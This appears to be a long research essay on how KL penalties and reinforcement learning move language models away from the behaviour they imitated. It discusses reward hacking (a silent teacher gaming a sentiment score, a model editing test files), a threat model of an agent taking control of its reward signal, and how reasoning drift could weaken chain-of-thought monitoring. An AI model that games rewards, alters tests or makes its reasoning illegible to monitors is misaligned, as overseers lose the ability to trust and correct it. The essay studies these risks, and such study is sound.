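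More capable optimization makes the problem worse. The theorem proves that a KL budget permits such policies, but a weak optimizer may never find one. A strong planner is more likely to find one. It can also behave exactly like the imitator, which uses none of the budget, until something new happens or it causes something new to happen.

This is a problem only if the reward is wrong. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to obtain it permanently is to take control of the reward signal. If the reward were correct, the theorem would just mean that the penalty allows good policies.

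### A teacher who stops talking

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and the constant d may be large, since it has to cover a planner. Language-model training also usually starts each episode afresh, so a policy would incur the switching penalty every time. But a language model gives every token some probability, so no behaviour is completely ruled out, and the risk depends on how small the penalty for bad behaviour is.

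Cohen and colleagues tested this with the base model of Mixtral 8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. Mixtral also served as the imitator for the teacher's part. A small sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward.

The researchers first tried a constant KL penalty per token, but the agent either ignored the penalty after finding a strategy with high reward or never learned anything. They then built a policy network that controls its own divergence and gave it a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token episode.

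With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns are short enough that many fit into an episode. The first few silent turns used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of it. The policy also changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too little to guarantee silence, but the policy used nearly all of it to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

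GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts and judged the base model the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 85% with the 10-nat policy. Doubling the length of the episodes without raising the budget halved the permitted divergence per token, but silent turns remained about as common with 10 nats and became more common with 20. A low divergence per token therefore doesn't rule out this behavior in a long conversation.

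This result suggests that the imitator, and not just the reward, may have been at fault. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the imitator gives it a probability of e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, and infer that the policy was further from people than from Mixtral. Their inference is plausible, but they did not check Mixtral's training data, and web text contains plenty of blank templates and broken transcripts. They also acknowledge that the experiment does not test the theory's claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple because they are optimal.

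The experiment is better evidence that a policy can take a one-off penalty to push a language model into a repetitive pattern, which the model then continues by itself. The sample was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. One commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, compares the result to adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier fail.

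### The opposite fault: an imitator that is too sure

Real networks often fail in the other direction. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose imitators learned from a few expert demonstrations. For each situation, such an imitator outputs a normal distribution over movements, with a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀. Away from the demonstrations, where it should be unsure, its σ₀ shrank towards zero. For a trained policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

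KL(π ‖ π₀) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the two means differ by 0.5. The divergence is 12.5 nats if σ₀ is also 0.1, but about 1,300 nats if σ₀ is 0.01. The penalty then overwhelms the reward and pulls the policy towards the imitator's guess in the situations where that guess is least reliable. The updates also become very large, because their size grows with 1/σ₀².

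To isolate the cause, the researchers reduced an imitator's variance while keeping its mean movements fixed. The penalty and the updates became extremely large, and learning slowed or collapsed. In another test, a simulated hand had to open a door. The imitators again shared the same mean movements, which alone opened the door in about 80% of attempts. When the variance came from neural networks, the policy trained to improve on those movements succeeded in at most 20%. Neither averaging several networks nor setting a minimum variance solved the problem.

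The method that worked used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. With this model's variance, the policy opened the door in nearly every attempt. The Gaussian process required more computation. On a simulated running task with 15,000 data points, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

This remedy creates the condition that Cohen and colleagues warn about, because when an imitator is suitably unsure in unfamiliar situations, the reward determines behavior there. That was fine for Rudner and colleagues, whose reward for opening the door was correct. If the reward is faulty, an optimizer exploits the same uncertainty. Better calibration is therefore not enough on its own, and developers who distrust their reward need a constraint that treats uncertainty differently.

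### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a more cautious one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed for a different purpose in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the leading hypotheses put the chance of some action at 11%, 22% and 44%, the imitator uses 11%. The probabilities it gives to all the actions then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the person what to do.

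If the true description of the person is among the leading hypotheses, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A KL budget measured against the imitator is then at least as strict as one measured against the person, and it rules out anything the person would never do. A parameter α controls how many hypotheses count as leading. The true one always stays among them with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight.

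The 2021 paper includes a toy example in which the imitator recommends restaurants for a travel agent's three fussy clients. It chooses among about half a million hypotheses, and each run involves roughly 12,000 recommendations. In 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than this performance. It limits the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking. In the example, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all hypotheses start with equal weight. The theorem therefore ensures that requests eventually become rare, but not within any useful time. It also requires the true description of the person to be among the hypotheses, and someone has to choose α without knowing w.

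Nobody has a practical version for large neural networks. An obvious approximation is to train several networks and use the lowest probability any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible. The door experiment supports their caution, because groups of networks remained overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. If the networks all made the same mistake, they would not trigger a request for help.

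The method also limits what an AI can do. In the LessWrong comments, one reader objects that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Someone might gladly reward a cure for malaria, the reader points out, even if no person would have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues largely accept this, and claim only that the method could allow performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe.

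### Capping the probability ratio

Another option is to limit how much more likely any single action can become. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's proposed agent, the quantilizer. It ranks the imitator's possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the imitator's probabilities. With q at 1%, the quantilizer is 100 times as likely as the imitator to take each action in the top group, and it never takes the rest. If actions can do hidden harm, measured as zero or more, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times the imitator's. No other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves more expected utility.

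A cap and a KL penalty can rank the same two policies in opposite order. The policy in the earlier Pareto example made certain extreme outputs ten million times as likely as the imitator did, at a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. A service with ten million requests a day would produce such an output about a hundred times a day under that policy, but about once every three years under a cap of 100. Yet a quantilizer that uses the whole cap diverges from the imitator by ln 100, or 4.6 nats, about 30,000 times as much as the policy the cap rules out.

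The cap also limits the damage from a poor imitator. If Mixtral gives a silent conversation a probability of 1 in 22,000, a cap of 100 allows at most 1 in 220, whereas a budget of 10 nats allows silence every time. But the cap doesn't correct the imitator's error, and a person might never have been silent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it, and raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. If 1% of the heap is rotten, a cap of 100 allows a rotten apple to be picked every time.

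A cap limits rare successes as much as rare disasters. If an imitator honestly solves a hard problem in 0.01% of attempts, a policy under a cap of 100 can honestly solve it in at most 1%. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do. Its imitation of a person will rarely produce a solved puzzle, so a quantilizer based on that imitation will usually fail too, unless q is very small.

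Long tasks are also a problem. If developers cap the increase in probability at a factor of 100 for each of ten successive decisions, the probability of a particular sequence can still rise by a factor of 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. To prevent this, they would have to cap the whole sequence, which leaves very little room for improvement at each step. MIRI also lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle badly.

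Rényi divergence connects these constraints. It is a family of measures with an adjustable order:

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = [1/(α − 1)] · ln Σ π(a)^α · π₀(a)^(1−α)

The α here is unrelated to the cautious imitator's α. As the order approaches 1, the measure becomes KL divergence. As the order approaches infinity, the measure becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, so limiting it caps that ratio. Orders in between penalize large increases in probability more than KL does, without prohibiting them. At order 2, the measure is about 4.6 nats for the Pareto policy, compared with 0.00015 nats under KL.

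### Penalizing the states a policy reaches

A policy can choose nearly the same actions as its reference and still reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated controller that supplies insulin to people with diabetes. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so it learns to give slightly less than normal at each step, and the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

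They therefore compare how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. They measure the difference with chi-squared divergence, written χ², which is the average under the new policy of the ratio between the two frequencies, minus 1. Let r be the correlation between the reward used in training and the true reward, over the situations the reference policy visits. If training raises the measured reward by G standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

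(1/r) · [G − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

standard deviations. With r at 0.8, G at 1.5 and χ² at 4, that is a gain of at least 0.375. If χ² is 9, the bound is negative and guarantees no improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a guarantee in general.

They compared the penalties in several simulations with faulty rewards, three of which appear below.

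| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| RL, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| RL, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| RL, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| RL on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

*True reward, median of five runs. Higher (less negative) is better.*

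The KL penalty on actions prevented disaster in all three cases but brought almost no improvement in two of them. The χ² penalty on states and actions did better in every case. For glucose, it performed almost as well as training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it fell far short of that. These results use the penalty weight that gave each method its best true reward, and developers who don't know the true reward couldn't choose the weight this way. The theorem suggests a weight, but calculating it requires an estimate of r.

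The method is also harder to run. Developers can calculate a penalty on actions directly from the two policies' probabilities, but they have to estimate how often each policy visits a state. Laidlaw and colleagues trained another network to tell the two policies' visits apart, and any mistakes it makes distort the penalty. The reference policy still matters, because the method guarantees improvement over that policy, not over the people it may have learned from.

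For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalizing states and penalizing actions are equivalent, so the only remaining choice was between χ² and KL. χ² scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ when language models hold long conversations or use tools, because the model's actions then affect what it encounters next.

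## How far does reinforcement learning move language models from what they imitated?

The question matters most for reasoning models, because developers train them heavily on checkable rewards and often use little or no KL penalty. Some researchers find that this training mostly makes a model more likely to do what it could already do, which is called sharpening, while others find that long training on hard tasks produces abilities the model lacked after imitation training. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it is only a rough guide to the leading models of late 2026.

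### Why RL tends to find nearby solutions

Many tasks have several good solutions, and RL tends to find one close to the starting policy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and the robot model OpenVLA on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with SFT and RL under different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills. The RL reward was based only on success, with no KL penalty. RL improved performance on the new task and left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged. SFT reached similar performance only by forgetting a good deal.

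Suppose, for example, that a model answers a question correctly in 30% of attempts, using a common method in 29.9% and a rare one in 0.1%. If RL removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in the same proportions, the model uses the common method 99.7% of the time, and its divergence from the starting model, KL(π ‖ π₀), is ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. No policy that always answers correctly is closer to the starting model. A model that perfectly copies a teacher who uses only the rare method is equally accurate but 6.9 nats away.

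Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient converges to the nearest always-correct policy under idealized conditions. One condition is that if a model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them. Real networks don't generally satisfy this condition, and Li, Pandey and Chen showed in their multiplication experiment that shared parameters can considerably shift the mix of accepted answers.

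Two differences between RL and SFT could explain the result. RL learns from the model's own outputs, and it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the science questions. A version of RL that learned only from the model's own correct answers forgot as little as GRPO did, while a method that learned from right and wrong answers from other sources forgot about as much as SFT. The model therefore stays close to where it started because it learns from its own outputs.

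They also found that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting on old ones. In a toy experiment, a small network learned to label handwritten digits, and any label of the right parity counted as correct. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models it explained 71%. SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when they chose the digit labels to keep divergence as small as possible.

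A second study also found that RL preserves general skills. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and then taught it mathematics. SFT lowered its average score on six non-mathematical benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while RL left it essentially unchanged.

These results are weaker evidence about norms, because the tests mostly measured skills and the preference for nearby solutions applies only among policies that earn the same reward. If editing the test file earns more reward than honest work, the nearest policy with the highest reward is one that edits the test file.

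### RL can settle on a single way of answering

RL can keep a model close to the imitator it started from and still remove most of the imitator's variety. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) could measure this loss in *Echo Chamber* because they had pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, and knew exactly what was in the data. The data included three sets of worked mathematics problems in recognizably different formats, two with solutions in computer code and one with solutions in ordinary language. After pretraining, they ran RL on grade-school mathematics problems and tracked which format each answer followed.

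Within one pass through the problems, a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three datasets came to answer almost entirely in the format of TinyGSM, one of the code datasets. Its accuracy rose fastest during the same period. The 1-billion-parameter models usually ended up answering in ordinary language instead.

RL usually moved models to the format in which they had been most accurate beforehand, but not always. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the format of OpenMathInstruct1, the other code dataset, and 28% in TinyGSM's. RL moved it to TinyGSM's format. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the resulting model started with a similar mix, but RL moved it to OpenMathInstruct1's format, although its answers in TinyGSM's format had been more accurate. It ended up solving fewer problems than the first model.

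RL therefore amplified something that pretraining had supplied, as the sharpening view predicts. Yet a format that had accounted for about a quarter of the answers became nearly universal, and another nearly vanished. If the formats had been honest and dishonest ways of passing a test, few people would describe that as a small change. (The three datasets were themselves written by language models, so the experiment concerns imitation in general, not the survival of human habits.)

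### Base models catch up when given many attempts

The best-known evidence for sharpening uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models solved more problems once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version.

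The two curves can cross because pass@1 measures how often a model succeeds on a single attempt, while pass@k at large k depends mostly on how many problems it can solve at least occasionally. A base model that solves every problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@128 of 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or 92%. If RL raises its success rate to 80% on half the problems and reduces it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises to 40% but pass@128 falls to 50%. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training problems similarly rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

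Because a model with hundreds of attempts could guess the right number, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems. The model had produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 problems it solved. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since each answer must pass a set of tests.

Later work on other models supports the main finding. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered correctly only after RL. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

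*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) studied 20 released RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained from models that already wrote long chains of thought. It divided each model's gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, answering correctly more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model had seemed able to solve, just 3.5% remained in that group after more attempts or a closer reading.

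Where the starting model normally finished in time, the gain came mostly from reliability. Yang used a language model to identify the step that explained why the RL model answered correctly and the starting model didn't. In a random sample of problems, it found 26 such steps, all of which also appeared in the starting model's other attempts. The starting model often wrote the right step and then failed to carry it through.

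### Small changes can redirect a whole answer

Several studies measure the size of the change inside the network. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted each model's weights before RL from its weights afterwards. For models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the difference was 10 to 100 times smaller than the difference made by SFT or by distillation, which is imitation of a stronger model. They then kept only the largest rank-one component of each weight matrix's change and scaled it up to the size of the full change. A rank-one change detects a single pattern in a layer's input and responds by adding more or less of one fixed vector to the output. Models with only these components were on average 99% as accurate as the fully trained ones. (The paper describes this as 99% of the gain, but the ratio includes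 accuracy that the base model already had.)

Some researchers also reported that RL changes only a small fraction of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to the number format used in training, which rounds very small updates to zero. When they used a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse, but the models performed identically. They also found that the updates had full rank, which is compatible with Cai and colleagues' result if one component is much larger than the others.

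The size of the weight change is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. In the digit experiment, measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for KL divergence. Some networks forgot after small weight changes, while others went through large ones without forgetting. A single component could also be enough to switch a model between two habits it already has.

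RL can raise a model's accuracy by changing only a small share of its tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Wherever its preferred next token differed from that of a version trained with RL, they used the RL model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%.

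The tokens borrowed from the RL model made up 4% of the answer but changed far more of it. The average solution grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, because each borrowed token affected everything the base model wrote after it. Just starting every solution with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. Using the base model's preferred token where the two models disagreed helped much less than using the RL model's. Sharpening the base model's whole distribution gave no consistent improvement on these problems. So RL changed particular token choices rather than only making the model more confident in its existing preferences.

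### Longer training and harder tasks

The best-known challenge to the sharpening view is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model unusually long RL training. They report that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed regardless of the number of attempts, and they conclude that RL can find new solutions given enough time and unfamiliar tasks. But their published curves stop at 256 attempts, and a starting model that solved a task once in 10,000 attempts would usually fail all 256.

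Yang included a later version, ProRL v2, in the comparison of 20 models. At the token limit used in training, ProRL v2's entire gain on physics came from finishing its answers within the limit. Across all 20 models, the number of training steps was almost unrelated to how many new problems a model could reliably solve. But Yang tested physics and mathematics, whereas Liu and colleagues' claim was about novel kinds of task.

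RL's effects are easier to see in chess, because a program can judge every move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and ran RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it more often raised correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves. These two effects help explain why RL consistently raised pass@1 but hardly changed pass@16 in the larger models. A move with a probability of 4% appears on average once in 25 attempts, so the models could probably have found most of these correct moves before RL.

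The stage before RL may also matter. Bansal and colleagues found that RL after SFT raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to the base model raised both. They conclude that SFT causes the narrowing. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models went straight from pretraining to RL and still narrowed. The two results may differ because 32 attempts are too few for a base model to catch up with the RL-trained one.

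RL might also create new abilities by combining old ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which a model had learned functions such as f and g but had never seen them combined as f(g(x)). RL taught it to combine them, and it could then do so in new settings. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using arrangements of operations that were new to them.

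*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to this. Its models could already solve single problems in a form of modular arithmetic, and the researchers used RL to train them on chains of three to five problems. RL worked well if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but otherwise brought no improvement. Whether RL can teach a model to combine skills without earlier examples seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on whether the model ever combines two skills by accident.

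### When does reliability become a new ability?

Part of this dispute is about terminology. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so no test would record a success. If RL raises the rate to 95% per step, the chance becomes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, even though the model has learned no new steps. Byrnes makes this point about *ProRL*, and doubts that such a change should be called a new solution.

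| Success rate per step | Chance of solving the problem | Chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10⁻²⁰ | effectively zero |
| 50% | about one in a million | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 56% |
| 95% | 36% | effectively certain |

By the pass@k test, a base model at 70% per step probably has the ability already, while one at 50% almost certainly lacks it. Both know every step. The test therefore depends heavily on the length of the problem, and its results on competition mathematics may not carry over to an agent that works for hours. (The calculation assumes that steps succeed independently and that the model can't recover from a mistake, which makes it too pessimistic about real models.)

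Raising the probability from 10% to 95% at each step adds 2.0 nats of KL divergence per step, or about 40 nats over all 20. If each step takes 50 tokens, the average is only 0.04 nats per token, so an observer looking at one token at a time would see little change.

RL never introduces tokens outside the base model's distribution, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, sets out an argument that RL can therefore never extend a model's abilities. But this restriction rules out almost nothing in practice, because a language model gives every token some probability.

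Whether a behaviour is new in this sense matters little for conduct. A plan to deceive someone may consist entirely of steps that the imitator sometimes took, each for an innocent reason. If RL makes the whole sequence reliable, people will encounter behaviour that the imitator would never have shown them.

### How much of a model comes from imitation?

Byrnes argues in his 2026 essay that imitation still supplies most of what language models can do. He compares RLVR to an elephant in the room and imitation to Mount Everest, though he doesn't dispute that RLVR is very useful.

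Byrnes first argues that RLVR gives a model far less information than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token, because the text supplies the correct next one. In RLVR, an attempt of 10,000 tokens may receive only a verdict of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit, or about half a bit if the model succeeds 10% of the time. He estimates that even if RLVR used half of all training compute, it might provide only 0.01% of the information.

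In his second argument, Byrnes counts "bits of selection", the number of times training doubles the probability of success. In his invented example, a random policy completes a task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Imitation raises this to 0.1% (322 bits), and RL then raises it to 90% (about 10 bits). In the 20-step problem above, RL would contribute 65 bits. Byrnes argues that a random policy would also do far worse on such longer problems, so imitation would still contribute much more than RL.

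He applies the same reasoning to mathematical results that language models produced in 2026, such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Mathematicians could follow that argument using concepts they already had. AlphaZero, by contrast, was trained with RL alone and went beyond centuries of accumulated human knowledge of chess and Go. The comparison supports the view that RLVR has not built a separate body of knowledge. It doesn't show how much RLVR contributed to finding the proof, because RLVR could have helped by making the model reliable enough to complete a long proof made of familiar steps.

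One commenter objected that the amount of information is the wrong measure for goals, because a goal may take very little information to specify. Pretraining supplies countless facts, such as what pastry a particular bakery is known for, and almost none of them affect whether a model is safe. Byrnes broadly agreed but pointed out that pretraining also supplies goals. For example, a base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and the same prediction becomes goal-directed action once the model can use tools.

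The objection seems right to me, judging by the earlier cheating example. Raising the rate of cheating from 0.1% to 50% takes 9 bits of selection, about as many as raising a useful skill from 0.1% to 90%. Both amounts are tiny compared with what pretraining contributes, so we can't tell from a small count whether RL has made a model competent or dishonest. Byrnes's argument is therefore no reason to expect good conduct learned from people to last.

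Another commenter questioned Byrnes's suggestion that if RLVR provides 0.01% of the information, it should also cause about 0.01% of the change in the weights, unless the learning rates differ greatly. When an attempt succeeds, the algorithm makes every token in it more likely, much as if the attempt were a demonstration, so one bit of reward can produce thousands of tokens' worth of updates.

The balance may also be shifting toward RL. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, Shen and colleagues found that the best share of compute to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. It is also harder to tell imitation's effects from RL's when developers fine-tune one model on the outputs of another trained with RL. The fine-tuned model learns by imitation, but RL partly shaped the outputs it imitates. Byrnes counts this kind of fine-tuning as RL.

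### Why many recipes dropped the KL penalty

In RLHF, the KL penalty helps keep the policy producing the kinds of output that the reward model can judge. RLVR gives developers less reason to use the penalty, because a program that compares a final answer with the correct one doesn't become less accurate as the model's style changes. Test suites still have loopholes, but developers may prefer to fix those directly. The penalty also takes extra compute, because a frozen copy of the imitator has to process every training output. Yue and colleagues removed the penalty in their 2025 comparison of RL algorithms "to avoid constraining model learning", following two earlier recipes, DAPO and Oat-Zero.

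At the weights developers often use, the penalty hardly restrains rewarded behaviour. If an imitator passes a test 0.1% of the time, a policy that always passes must diverge from it by at least 6.9 nats. With a weight β of 0.001, the penalty for that divergence is 0.007 units of reward, while the gain from passing is almost 1. Even with β at 0.01, the penalty is only 0.07. A small penalty has more influence on the choice among answers that all pass, because they earn the same reward.

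This fits what Zhao and colleagues saw in 2025. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.01 instead of 0.001, their 150-million-parameter model kept some of its ordinary-language answers, reached about the same accuracy, and maintained its pass@64. Removing the penalty gave results similar to the weaker setting. But when Yue and colleagues added a penalty of 0.001 to the training of a Qwen2.5 model, pass@1 was about the same and pass@128 was much lower. It is hard to see why a pull towards a more varied model would reduce variety, and a single comparison can't settle the question.

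*ProRL* kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model in training. This kind of penalty limits how fast a policy moves, but not how far it eventually gets from the original imitator. So "trained with a KL penalty" can mean quite different things, even among published recipes. Companies with leading closed models generally don't publish this part of their training, so outsiders can't assume that a penalty keeps any current model close to what it learned from people.

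## Does reasoning training pull a model's language away from human language?

The chain of thought is a natural place to look for drift, because RLVR usually scores the final answer and ignores the reasoning before it. If x is the prompt, z the reasoning text and y the correct answer, the expected reward is the probability that the model ends with y:

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

The sum runs over every text z that the model might write. Two texts that lead to the right answer equally often earn the same reward, even if one is plain English and the other is unreadable.

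The model still has an indirect incentive to reason in English. It reads its own reasoning before it answers, and it learned to read from human text, so at the start of RL the most useful reasoning is probably reasoning that a person could also follow. To drift far from English, a model has to change how it reads as well as how it writes.

Developers care about this because they oversee models partly by reading their reasoning. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than watching only its actions and outputs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and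 colleagues (2025) raised the possibility that RLVR no longer rewards legible reasoning, and Sullivan and Koller set out to test it.

### Drift before reasoning models

Researchers first saw language drift in agents that learned to communicate through RL. As Sullivan and Koller recount, Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) rewarded groups of agents for reaching goals, without teaching them a human language, and the agents invented a code whose symbols combined somewhat like words. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) instead started from language models. Their agents played referential games, in which one player describes an item and another picks it out. The meanings of some words shifted.

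In such games, a word can change its meaning without hurting performance, as long as both players make the same change. A reasoning model needs even less agreement, because the same network writes and reads the notes.

The best-known case in a large model is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly from a base model. Its developers (Guo et al., 2025) reported that its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. A penalty on mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance.

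Sullivan and Koller interpret that result as support for their theory, though they doubt that language mixing is drift in the full sense, because bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence. The base model could already write both languages, so RL may have changed only how often it switched between them.

### What the theorems establish

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as

LD(π) = E[KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

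where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and the average is over prompts x. Nobody can calculate P, but the proofs only require that it exists and stays fixed.

Because human language comes first in this divergence, drift is large when a model stops writing things that people would write, even if it writes nothing strange. A model that always gives the same flawless English solution has infinite drift because it gives every other human solution zero probability. A model that writes gibberish half the time and otherwise writes exactly as people do has a drift of at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The definition is therefore a better measure of lost human usage than of illegibility.

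Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that an RLVR run, which they define as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, can end arbitrarily far from human language. To prove it, they consider a model that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, then gives the right answer. They mix this model into the starting model in steadily increasing proportion. The reward never falls below its starting level, while the probability of everything else people would write shrinks towards zero.

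This proves that the reward permits unlimited drift, but training may not produce it. RL learns from samples, which will almost never include the text people are least likely to write. The imagined model must also answer correctly after writing nonsense, which a model that relies on its written reasoning can't do. Sullivan and Koller's own experiments illustrate this reliance. When they replaced a model's reasoning with text of similar length from another problem, the probability of its original answer fell by roughly 0.3 to 0.9 on average, depending on the model and the run.

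The second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has a finite limit on drift, because it keeps pulling the model towards a fixed dataset. The limit can be enormous, since it grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the dataset. If each token in a 100-token text is half as likely in the dataset as in human writing, the ratio for that text is 2¹⁰⁰, and the limit in the proof is at least about 10³⁰ nats. The dataset may also be unlike human writing, for instance if it consists of another model's peculiar reasoning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular SFT run can drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

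Their third theorem is that for any cap on drift, a looser cap allows a higher maximum reward. From this they draw their most discouraging conclusion, that developers can't prevent drift while also maximizing reward. They also suggest that monitorability can't be improved without harming performance at the frontier.

The proof depends on the fact that people sometimes give wrong answers. A model that never does so has abandoned part of the human distribution, so its drift is infinite by definition, however clearly it writes. We can calculate how much drift a given accuracy requires. If people answer correctly with probability h, the smallest drift that allows an accuracy of a is

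h · ln(h/a) + (1 − h) · ln[(1 − h)/(1 − a)]

A model achieves this minimum by writing what people write and changing only the balance between right and wrong solutions.

| Model's accuracy | Drift needed if people succeed 90% of the time | Drift needed if people succeed once in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.14 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 99.9% | 0.37 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 99.99% | 0.60 nats | 9.2 nats |
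| 100% | infinite | infinite |

A model could produce any of the finite figures without using an unusual word. Even in the last column, it could write the same solution as the rare person who succeeds.

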